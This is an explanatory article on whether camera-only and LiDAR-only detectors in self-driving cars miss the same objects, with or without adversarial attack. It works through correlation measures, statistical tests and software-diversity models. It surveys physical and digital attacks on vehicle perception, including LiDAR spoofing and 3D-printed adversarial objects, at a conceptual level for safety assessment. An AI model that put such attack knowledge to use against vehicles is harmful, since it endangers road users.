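# Do Separately Trained Camera and LiDAR Detectors Fail Together Under Adversarial Attack?

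## What it means for two detectors to fail together

An object detector is a trained model that takes in sensor data and returns a list of the objects around a vehicle or robot, usually as labelled boxes that show where each one is. Many self-driving vehicles run detectors on more than one sensor, most often on cameras and on LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. Their engineers expect one detector to catch what the other misses. Two detectors fail together when both miss the same object. The benefit of having two depends largely on how rarely this happens, and an attacker who can alter the scene or the sensor data may make it far more common than it is in ordinary traffic.

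### What each detector receives and returns

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is one of the standard datasets of the field, with 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars carrying six cameras and a LiDAR. A camera-only detector receives six colour images of 1600 by 900 pixels, which together cover the full circle around the car, and calibration data giving each camera's position and direction. It outputs a set of three-dimensional boxes, each with a category, as *FQ-PETR* (2025) describes for one such detector. Images contain no distances, so the detector has to estimate them, and its boxes are often some way from the true position.

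A LiDAR-only detector receives a point cloud, the set of points where laser pulses were reflected. The nuScenes scanner records up to 1.4 million points a second, with an accuracy of about two centimetres and a range of about 70 metres. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, describe the detector's output as a list of oriented 3D boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A point cloud locates objects precisely but contains no colour, and it gets sparser with distance, so a distant pedestrian may appear as only a handful of points. The two sensors therefore tend to perform poorly under different conditions, which is the physical reason to expect one to compensate for the other.

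Unlike a pair of detectors, a fusion model combines camera and LiDAR data to produce a single output, so there is no second output to compare it with. It may also depend heavily on one sensor. When *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all the LiDAR points, the fusion models of the time found no objects, even though their cameras were still working.

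### What counts as a miss

Identifying a miss requires a reference list of the objects that are really there and a rule for matching a detector's boxes to that list. Human annotators supply the list, but the matching rules vary. Under the nuScenes rule, a box matches an object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground, and the score is averaged over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Other work requires the boxes to overlap. Caesar and colleagues avoided overlap because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one at all, which makes image-based detectors hard to compare.

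Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, used an overlap rule to ask, object by object, which of two detectors had succeeded. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR-only detector, TransFusion-L, over the same nuScenes scenes. Seen from above, a detector's box had to overlap the true box by more than 0.3 (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover), and the confidence threshold was also 0.3. Over 187,544 labelled objects, with no attacker involved, the outcomes were these:

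| | LiDAR-only detector finds the object | LiDAR-only detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-only detector finds the object | 37.8% | 8.6% |
| Camera-only detector misses it | 22.4% | 31.2% |

Both detectors missed nearly a third of the objects, and distance accounts for much of this. They both missed 5.2% of objects within 10 metres of the car and 58.3% of those beyond 50 metres. The count also depends on thresholds. A pedestrian counts as missed if a detector reports it with a confidence of 0.25 or places the box a metre to the side. An attack can therefore cause a miss by pushing the confidence or the position past a threshold, even if the detector still responds to the object.

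The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point fell on it, and the official scoring leaves out objects without any. The benchmark therefore does not count failures on objects that returned no points to those sensors, even when the objects are clearly visible in the camera images.

### Degrees of independent training

"Independently trained" can mean several things. At minimum, the two detectors started training from different random values. They may also differ in architecture, training data, sensor, or developer, and a pair can have some of these differences without the others.

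Some differences between networks seem to reduce shared errors more than others. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and small photographs, using every combination of same or different data, architecture and method of setting the random starting values. Changing the architecture or the starting values had almost no effect on how much the two networks' errors coincided. Separate training data clearly reduced the overlap, but even the most separate pairs had an error correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means identical failures. These were toy problems, and Gottschalk et al. warn that their findings do not directly apply to sensors as physically different as cameras and LiDAR.

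Detectors that researchers download and compare usually share training data. The nuScenes dataset, which developers of both camera-only and LiDAR-only detectors use, has an official split of 700 training, 150 validation and 150 test scenes. *PETR* (2022), a camera-only detector, uses that split and borrows a training step, the random rotation of the true boxes, from CenterPoint, a LiDAR-based detector. Cao and colleagues used officially released weights for both detectors. The detectors in such a pair use different sensors, but they generally train on the same streets, ten object classes and human-drawn boxes.

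Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that a detector trained on ten classes cannot report an eleventh, and that the nuScenes list excludes police vehicles. Two detectors trained on that list both lack the class, and the benchmark will never record this as a shared failure because its reference list lacks it too.

Developers can reduce what the two detectors share. For the Waymo Open Dataset, described in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), annotators drew 3D boxes in the LiDAR data and, separately, 2D boxes in the camera images, so a developer could train each detector on its own labels. *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, from Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes two separate fleets of test vehicles, one with only cameras and one with only radar and LiDAR. The fleets share neither sensors nor recordings, but the same company develops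 both systems.

### Why redundancy depends on independence

Suppose a car brakes whenever either of its two detectors reports an obstacle, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if both miss it. Each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, meaning a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the two rates multiply and the pair misses 1 in 1,000,000. If the detectors always miss the same obstacles, the pair misses 1 in 1,000 and the second detector adds nothing. Testing each detector alone can't distinguish these cases, because each detector's miss rate is the same in both.

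Most of the benefit disappears long before the second extreme. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the failures, the pair in this example would miss about 11 objects in a million, eleven times as many as if the detectors failed independently.

Developers rely on the multiplication because rare failures take an enormous amount of driving to observe. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) starts from a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours and argues that two independent subsystems could meet it if each failed no more than once in 10,000 hours. (Multiplying the hourly rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, so the target leaves a tenfold margin.) Mobileye says the chance that its own design misses a critical object is the product of the chances that the camera subsystem and the radar and LiDAR subsystem each miss it. Mobileye's *True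 Redundancy* says this reduces the test data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

Gottschalk and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption of independence. They calculate that the approach reduces the test data needed only if the correlation is about as small as the failure rate of a single subsystem, and that showing this takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. If they are right, developers can neither simply assume independence nor verify it with much less testing.

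In Cao and colleagues' figures for a real camera–LiDAR pair, the camera-only detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the LiDAR-only detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, 21.3% of objects would go undetected by both, but the observed share was 31.2%. The figures are not a direct test of Mobileye's claim, because Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, while the table above includes every distant object in every labelled frame. They do show that separate sensors are not enough to make misses independent, at least when near and far objects are pooled.

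### What an attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, or to an object in the scene, chosen to make a model fail. For a camera, it may be a slight change to pixel values that a person would hardly notice, or a pattern printed on a surface. For LiDAR, *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes moving points by small amounts, removing points, and adding a few synthetic ones. These three changes are digital attacks because they edit the data after the sensor has recorded it. A physical attack changes the object itself or the signal that reaches the sensor, as when an attacker sends false laser returns into a LiDAR, a method called spoofing.

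A second sensor is also regarded as a defence against adversarial attacks. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) explains that the extra sensor provides information for checking a detection. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues point out that this defence assumes an attacker does not, or cannot, attack all the sensors at once.

Independence between the detectors' failures protects less against an attacker than against chance. The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 describes objects as they happen to turn up on the road, but an attacker can design the object. If any inputs defeat both detectors, the risk depends on how hard those inputs are to find and produce. They may be harder to find and produce when the detectors' failures have a low correlation on ordinary roads, but this is not guaranteed.

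### Four situations under one name

Studies of attacks on several models report shared failures, but "shared" can refer to four situations, and a result about one does not apply to the others without further argument.

(a) Two models of one sensor type receive the same altered input. For example, an experimenter changes the pixels of a photograph and runs two camera-only detectors on the altered file. Because the input is identical, any difference in outcome comes from the models. If the experimenter designed the change to fool both at once, a joint miss proves that some input can fool both, but not that anyone could find one without access to both models.

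(b) The attacker builds the attack on one model and then tries it on another. If the second model also fails, the attack has transferred. Transfer matters because an attacker may not have the software that runs in a particular car but can train or download a substitute. Both models may receive the same altered file, as in (a), but the two cases differ in what the attacker knew when making it. Researchers often report the share of attacks successful on the first model that also work on the second. This share leaves out attacks that failed on the first model, so it is not the chance that a new attack will make both fail.

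(c) One physical object reaches both sensors. A camera–LiDAR pair needs this separate case because pixel changes alter colour values on a fixed grid, and a LiDAR detector takes a point cloud, which is a collection of coordinates with no such grid. If an experimenter alters only the image file, the LiDAR-only detector still runs on clean data and its output does not change. A single perturbation that both detectors share therefore has to exist in the scene, where the camera photographs it and the laser strikes it.

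Paint alone will mostly affect the camera, although it can change how strongly a surface reflects the laser, and Caesar and colleagues call reflectance an important feature of LiDAR data. Shape affects both sensors. The attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* manipulates the shape of a 3D-printed object so that the image and the point cloud change consistently, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR. Yulong Cao and colleagues report a success rate above 90% across object types and fusion algorithms, but they attacked systems that combine the two sensors, so the figure does not measure how often two separate detectors both miss an object. The attack also transferred between fusion algorithms, so (b) and (c) can occur together. *AdvMTO* (2026) also uses adversarial objects to attack multimodal 3D detection. The attacker in (c) is constrained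 because one shape determines both the image and the scan, so it cannot be optimized for each separately.

(d) An attacker runs two coordinated attacks at once, one per sensor. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) surveyed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most attack a single sensor. To illustrate the gap, they simulated an infrared laser attack combined with LiDAR spoofing. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) also coordinates camera and LiDAR spoofing. Both create false objects rather than hiding real ones, but an attacker could pair two hiding attacks in the same way. The two attacks must agree in time and place, but each can be tailored to its own sensor, so the detectors need not share a weakness. If each attack works 90% of the time and the outcomes are independent, both detectors still fail together 81% of the time.

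## How shared failure is measured

In all four situations, an experimenter can record whether detector A and detector B each missed a given object. Counting the objects with each combination of results fills a two-by-two table, and most measures of shared failure are calculated from it. In an invented example with 1,000 objects on ordinary roads, detector A misses 100 and detector B misses 50, including 30 that both miss.

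| | B misses | B finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| A finds | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

### Measures from one table

The joint failure rate is the share of objects that both detectors miss, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%. For a car that brakes whenever either detector reports an obstacle, this is the rate at which obstacles go unnoticed.

The coincidence ratio is the number of shared misses divided by the number expected if the two detectors failed independently. B misses 5% of all objects, so if its misses were independent of A's, it would also miss 5% of the 100 objects that A misses, which is 5 objects. It actually misses 30 of them, so the ratio is 6. The conditional miss rates show the same sixfold increase. B misses 30% of the objects that A misses, compared with 5% of all objects, and A misses 60% of the objects that B misses, compared with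 10% of all objects.

Failure correlation, or phi, puts the excess on a scale that runs to 1 for identical failures. Write down a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every object found, so that each detector has a record of 1,000 ones and zeros. Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two records. With pA and pB for the two miss rates, it is

phi = (joint failure rate − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

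The top line is 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.025. The bottom line is 0.300 × 0.218, or about 0.065, so phi is about 0.38.

Some published error correlations use a coefficient other than phi. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also records classification errors as ones and zeros, but computes phi_K because Pearson's coefficient can miss non-linear relationships between categories. That concern matters little for two yes/no records, because once the two miss rates are fixed, a single number determines the whole two-by-two table of outcomes. However, phi_K and phi values are not directly comparable.

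Error consistency, or kappa, starts from agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to find out whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two detectors agree on an object if both find it or both miss it. In the table they agree on 910 objects out of 1,000, which sounds like a close match, but accurate systems agree often whatever their errors look like. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, already agree on 90.5% of cases, as Athreya and Malladi (2026) note in *More Accurate, Less Human*. Kappa removes this chance agreement:

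kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement here is 0.10 × 0.05 for shared misses plus 0.90 × 0.95 for shared finds, which comes to 0.86. Kappa is therefore 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36.

Athreya and Malladi show that kappa's numerator is twice phi's, so both measures rescale the same excess of shared misses over chance. Kappa and phi are equal when the two detectors have the same miss rate, and kappa is closer to zero when the rates differ.

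The coincidence ratio means little without the miss rates. The camera–LiDAR pair that Cao and colleagues ran on nuScenes has a phi of about 0.40 by the same arithmetic, almost the same as the invented pair, but a coincidence ratio of only 1.5. The camera-only detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the LiDAR-only detector missed 39.8%. Detectors with miss rates that high would share many misses by chance, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.9 even if the camera-only detector had missed every object that the LiDAR-only detector missed.

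### The same measures under attack

Suppose an attacker now alters the same 1,000 objects. A misses 900, B misses 500, and 460 objects escape both.

| | B misses | B finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 460 | 440 | 900 |
| A finds | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Repeating the calculations gives this comparison:

| Measure | Ordinary roads | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 3% | 46% |
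| Both miss, if independent | 0.5% | 45% |
| Coincidence ratio | 6 | 1.02 |
| Phi | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| B misses, given that A misses | 30% | 51% |
| A misses, given that B misses | 60% | 92% |

The two detectors now fail together about fifteen times as often, while phi, kappa and the coincidence ratio have all moved almost to their values for independence. The correlations alone would correctly show that the attack made the detectors more independent statistically, but not that both are now more likely to miss the same pedestrian.

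The fall in phi is largely arithmetic. If A misses 900 of 1,000 objects and B misses 500, they must share at least 400 misses, because A detects only 100 objects, and can share at most 500, because B misses only 500. Independence predicts 450. Phi describes where the true count lies between 400 and 500, and doesn't measure the 400 shared misses that are unavoidable at these miss rates. Even if A missed every object that B missed, phi would be only 0.33.

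Coordinated attacks on two sensors can also cause frequent joint failure without any correlation between the failures. In the earlier example of two separate attacks that each work 90% of the time with independent outcomes, both detectors fail together 81% of the time and phi is zero. Conversely, two detectors that each miss only the same single object in 100,000 have a phi of 1, but an engineer might accept their joint failure rate.

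The joint failure rate measures the danger under the conditions tested, while correlation measures whether the detectors tend to fail on the same objects more often than their separate miss rates imply. Correlation helps predict how the pair will behave if those rates change and decide whether to replace one detector with a less similar one. A study of shared failure needs to report both measures. The simplest way is to print the four counts, since readers can calculate every measure in this section from them.

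### Testing whether the overlap is more than chance

A small excess of shared failures may be luck. The usual test comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used it in 1986 on 27 such programs, which they ran on the same million inputs. Let p1, p2 and so on be the observed failure rates of the N programs. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

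P0 = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pN)

The chance that exactly one program fails, P1, is the sum over all programs of the chance that this program fails and the rest do not. What remains, Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1, is the chance that two or more fail on the same input. Over n inputs, independence predicts n × Pmore such coincidences. If K is the number observed, then

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore))

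The z statistic is the difference between the observed number of coincident failures and the number expected under independence, in standard deviations. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 coincident failures, while the failure rates they list imply about 127. Their z was 100.51, and a z above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

For two detectors, Pmore is pA × pB. With Cao and colleagues' counts for 187,544 objects, the formula gives a z of about 104, slightly higher than for the 27 programs. Yet the detectors had only 1.5 times as many shared misses as independence would predict, while the programs had about ten times as many shared failures. Because z grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect, it can show that some dependence exists but is a poor guide to its strength.

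The attacked table has a z of 0.64, so the test does not come near rejecting independence for two detectors that jointly miss 46% of the objects. (The formula treats the miss rates as known. A test that allows for estimating them from the same 1,000 objects gives 2.1, still below 2.33.) With 100,000 objects in the same proportions, z would be 6.4 and the test would firmly reject independence, although the detectors would be the same.

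The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent trials. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs at random, but driving data come in sequences, and if both detectors miss a parked van in one frame, they will probably both miss it in the next. Each repetition inflates z without adding much evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest as a working assumption that frames stop being strongly related once the car has driven about ten metres. An experimenter can reduce the problem by counting each physical object once, or by treating whole scenes as the units of the test.

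### Transfer rates and falls in average precision

Papers on adversarial attacks rarely include a two-by-two table. They more often report the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful against one model that also succeed against a second. If the attacker built the attack in the example against A, the transfer rate to B is 460 / 900, or 51%. This is a conditional failure rate, the chance that B misses an object that A misses.

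The joint failure rate is the attack's success rate on A multiplied by its transfer rate. For the attack in the table, this is 0.90 × 0.51 = 0.46. An attack with a 90% transfer rate that fools A on only 10% of objects would make both detectors fail on 9% of objects, about a fifth as many as the attack in the table, despite its much higher transfer rate.

A transfer rate also means little without B's overall miss rate. Here B misses 50% of all the attacked objects, and its miss rate is only one percentage point higher for the objects A misses. The altered objects are hard for B in general, and those A misses are hardly harder than the rest. Some of B's misses may not come from the attack, since B missed 50 objects before they were altered. To isolate the attack's effect, an experimenter can count only the 880 objects that both detectors found beforehand, or test B with equally large random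 changes and subtract the misses those cause.

Transfer also depends on direction, unlike phi, kappa and the coincidence ratio. The same table gives 92% from B to A. This is not the transfer rate of an attack built on B, because that attack would produce different objects. Measuring that rate takes a second experiment with its own table.

Other studies report how much an attack lowers average precision (AP) or mAP, the mean of AP over object classes. AP summarises one detector's correct detections and false alarms over all confidence thresholds. Suppose an attack makes each of two detectors miss 500 of 1,000 objects and lose half its AP. The pair misses half the objects if both detectors miss the same 500, but none if they miss different halves. Each detector's AP can be the same in both cases, because it depends only on that detector's output and does not identify the missed objects.

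False detections and boxes that shift beyond the strictest matching distance lower AP, so AP can fall even when a detector misses no objects. Large falls in AP for both detectors are a reason to suspect shared failure, but only an object-by-object comparison can confirm it.

### Thresholds, unequal accuracy and detectors that never fail

Changing a threshold changes the correlation as well as the number of misses. In the ordinary-road example, the confidence threshold is 0.30. Suppose that, of the 70 objects only A missed, B reported 20 with a confidence between 0.30 and 0.35. If B's threshold is raised to 0.35, those 20 become misses. B then misses 70 objects, both detectors miss 50, and phi rises from 0.38 to 0.56, although neither detector has changed. Matching rules have a similar effect, particularly on a camera–LiDAR pair. Because the camera-only detector estimates depth poorly, a strict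 distance rule turns many of its detections into misses but hardly affects the LiDAR-only detector. A result that holds only at one threshold depends as much on the threshold as on the detectors, so a careful study repeats the table at several thresholds.

Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) show that if two systems differ in accuracy by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). In the ordinary-road table d is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.90. Under attack d is 0.40 and the ceiling drops to 0.31. An attack that hurts one detector much more than the other will therefore push kappa down, however similar the two may be in other respects. Qian and colleagues argue that this partly explains a well-known result of Geirhos and colleagues, who found very low consistency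 between people and image classifiers, because the people were much more accurate.

They also show in a simulation that kappa changes when two observers lean toward the same answer, even if the evidence each receives stays the same. They propose correlating the continuous quantities on which the two systems base their decisions, before a threshold turns them into a yes or no. The nearest equivalent for detectors would be to correlate the confidence scores that A and B give to the same object. This removes the confidence threshold but leaves the matching rule, and someone still has to decide what score to assign when a detector proposes no box near the object.

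Phi is undefined when one system never fails, because that system's failure record is all zeros and the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. This happens often with good systems. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 programs written by AI coding agents on a million inputs and compared the programs written in different languages pair by pair. Phi was undefined for 615 of the 761 pairs because at least one program never failed, so those pairs had no shared failures. Of the other 146 pairs, 81 had a phi of exactly 1, which is 55% of the pairs with a defined phi but only 11% of all pairs. Averaging only the defined values would make the programs look far more alike than they are.

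If an attack instead makes A miss every altered object, A's record is all ones and phi is again undefined, but the joint failure rate is still defined and equals B's miss rate. A study that excludes such cases because they have no valid correlation leaves out its most successful attacks.

### How much redundancy a small correlation costs

Turned around, the formula for phi gives the joint failure rate for any correlation. Suppose that both detectors have the same miss rate p, and write rho for the correlation between their failures, the same quantity as phi. The bottom line of the formula becomes p(1 − p), and so

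joint failure rate = rho × p(1 − p) + p²

When p is small, 1 − p is very nearly 1, and the rate is about rho × p + p², the form that Gottschalk and colleagues give. The p² is the rate under independence and rho × p is what the correlation adds. As soon as rho is larger than p, the added part is the greater of the two. With p = 0.001 and rho = 0.01, the sum is 0.00001 + 0.000001. This is the figure of 11 in a million from the earlier example, 11 times the independent value. Other correlations at the same miss rate give these results:

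| Failure correlation | Missed by both, per million objects | Improvement on one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500-fold |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91-fold |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7-fold |

The last row uses roughly the correlation that Gottschalk et al. found between image classifiers trained on separate data. A second detector is still worth having in every row, but multiplying the miss rates gives a good approximation of the joint miss rate only when the correlation is well below the individual miss rate. This condition is harder to meet with better detectors. A correlation of 0.01 makes almost no difference at p = 0.1, but accounts for most of the joint miss rate at p = 0.001.

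A developer who wants to rely on the multiplication therefore has to show that the correlation is tiny, which eliminates the savings in testing. For a target joint failure rate of 1 in a million, testing the pair directly takes about 3 million objects without a shared miss, because a pair that failed more often than that would have at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. If independence were certain, the developer would only need to show that each detector misses fewer than 1 object in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 objects per detector without a miss.

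To establish independence, however, the developer has to estimate the correlation precisely enough to show that it is below about 0.001. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N objects has a standard error of about 1/√N. Reducing this error to the order of p takes on the order of 1/p² objects, where p² is the joint failure rate that the developer set out to prove. A one-sided bound at 95% confidence requires about 2.7/p², or 2.7 million objects, compared with 3 million for the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues use this argument to show that proving independence takes about as much data as a direct test. This is the best case, since it assumes that the correlation is zero.

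The standard-error formula is rough when shared misses are this rare, but simple counting leads to the same conclusion. The pair misses 1 object in a million with no correlation and 2 in a million with a correlation of 0.001. Telling those rates apart requires driving past millions of objects to see several shared misses.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered three programs with majority voting, where the system fails if any two fail together. The chance that a given pair fails together therefore cannot exceed the chance that the system fails. Showing that the system fails less than once in a billion hours requires showing at least as low a rate of joint failure for every pair, which takes as much testing as the whole system would. In their example, each program fails once in a million runs and runs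 once a second. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability over an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much correlated failures increase the test data needed for automated driving. They started from German road deaths in 2019 and required an automated car to be ten times safer than human drivers. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between their failures would raise it to 37 billion, about 700 times as many as in the independent case.

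The result concerns only evidence from counting failures. A developer may have other grounds for expecting low correlation, such as the different physics of a camera and a laser scanner, and Gottschalk et al. accept indirect arguments provided someone can and does check the assumptions. Butler and Finelli were less willing to accept such arguments and judged those then offered for separately written programs too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. The arithmetic does not settle how far physical differences between sensors can replace the missing data.

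Attacks make failures common, so fewer objects are needed to measure how often both detectors fail. In the attacked table, 1,000 objects are enough to estimate the joint failure rate at 46%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. But that margin applies only to the attack the experimenter tried. Testing more objects narrows the margin but does not show how often both detectors would fail against a different shape or an attacker who knows more about them. A measured joint failure rate is therefore at best a lower bound on the rate the strongest attacker could cause.

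## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

One reason separately built systems fail on the same inputs is that some inputs are harder than others. A half-hidden pedestrian 60 metres away is hard for almost any detector to find, so two detectors will often both miss it, even if their developers had no contact. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this effect mathematically for separately written programs, and the same reasoning applies to detectors.

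### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee consider the population of all programs that teams might write for one specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. They model independent development as drawing programs from this population at random, with no draw influencing another. Inputs also arrive at random, each as often as it occurs in normal use.

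On any one input x, two programs drawn in this way each fail with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². For a known input, then, the failures are independent. Over all inputs, a single program fails at the average rate E[θ], while a pair fails together at the rate E[θ²]. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which gives the central result:

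joint failure rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Two programs written by teams that never communicated can therefore fail together more often than by chance.

Suppose 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001, meaning that a program has a 0.001 chance of failing on each, and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.1. One program fails on 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109 of inputs, or about 1.1%. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0109² of inputs, or 119 in a million. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or 1,001 in a million, which is 8.4 times higher even though the correlation between their failures is only 0.08.

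The excess arises because one program's failure makes it more likely that the input is hard. Before either program runs, the input has a 10% chance of being hard. Once the first program has failed, that chance is 92%, and the chance that the second program also fails rises from 1.1% to 9.2%. The review *Modelling software design diversity* gives this explanation.

Separately built programs have dependent failures when some inputs are harder than others. If every input made half of all programs fail, failures would be frequent but independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The effect is much larger when nearly all the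 difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. In an invented example in the review, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. Two programs then fail together about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how the variation affects a system that takes a majority vote. For one plausible spread of difficulty, in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, five programs would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent. With the variation included, the system needs seventeen programs to reach that rate.

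The equation describes the average over many randomly drawn pairs. The two systems in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that this doesn't refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove a coin biased. The difficulty function is also hard to measure, because estimating it for even one input requires many separately written programs. Detector developers can produce many versions somewhat more easily by repeating a training run with different random starting values, but that shows only how difficulty varies for one training procedure.

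### Two development methods, or two sensors

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, all programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different development method, such as another programming language or testing regime. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, because an input that often defeats programs written one way may rarely defeat programs written another way. The joint failure rate becomes

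E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two systems fail together less often than independence predicts.

For detectors, the two methods can be a camera and a LiDAR. Suppose each sensor has the difficulty pattern of the earlier example, so that 10% of objects are hard for it, with a miss rate of 0.1, and the other 90% are easy, with a miss rate of 0.001. Each detector misses 1.1% of objects however the two sets of hard objects overlap, but the joint miss rate depends heavily on the overlap:

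| Objects hard for both sensors | Missed by both, per million | Relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.18 times |
| 1% | 119 | 1.0 times |
| 5% | 511 | 4.3 times |
| 10% | 1,001 | 8.4 times |

If two detectors each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, both would be expected to fail on 1% of inputs (10% of 10%). Using different sensors does not guarantee independence, which depends on whether the same objects are hard to detect with both. Darkness makes objects harder to detect with a camera but not with a laser scanner, which supplies its own light, while distance makes objects harder to detect with either sensor.

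Ghanem (2026) states the condition behind the second case in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI models that write and test software. If one underlying factor drives both difficulties, and neither falls as the factor rises, their covariance can't be negative. Distance is such a factor. The excess of joint misses in Cao and colleagues' camera–LiDAR pair fits this explanation, although a single pair can't confirm a model of averages.

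Negative covariance is possible but hard to establish in advance. *Modelling software design diversity* reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment, in which the researchers had planted errors in programs. The review describes the second case as rather contrived. Detecting the negative correlation took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, more than any real project would have.

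Overall failure rates matter as well as covariance. The review describes a case in which method B's programs fail on different inputs from method A's, but fail so often overall that one A program and one B program do worse together than two A programs. Similarly, two LiDAR-only detectors could miss fewer objects together than a LiDAR-only detector paired with a much weaker camera-only one.

Partial knowledge of difficulty can be enough to limit how often two systems could fail together. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a system with one software channel and one hardware-only channel, and derives an upper bound on joint failure from the software's overall failure rate and the variation in the hardware's difficulty. The same idea applies to the example above. Suppose a developer knows which objects are hard for the LiDAR-only detector, but knows only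 the overall miss rate of the camera-only one. In the worst case, all the camera's misses fall on objects that are hard for LiDAR, and both detectors miss the same 1,090 objects in a million. Without knowing the LiDAR's difficulty pattern, the developer could only set the upper limit at 10,900.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Both equations average over the inputs seen in normal use. Ghanem stresses that whether two systems fail independently depends on the distribution of inputs, and an attacker changes that distribution. In the first example, an attacker who presented only the hard objects would raise the joint miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. The misses would also become independent, because every object presented would be equally difficult.

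Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately built systems fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, except for inputs that have no chance of occurring in use. This exception doesn't matter for random failures, because those inputs contribute nothing to the average, but an attacker can design exactly such inputs.

An attacker who doesn't know which detectors a car uses needs an input with high θ, one that defeats a large share of all plausible detectors. If the attacker has copies of both detectors, the input only has to defeat those two, even if it would fool few others.

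When difficulty is high, majority voting also makes errors more likely. If an attacked input defeats 60% of the detectors in a population, a majority vote of three randomly drawn detectors will be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one detector alone. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding more versions to the vote raises the error rate further. A car that brakes when either of two detectors reports an obstacle has a lower miss rate, 36%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one.

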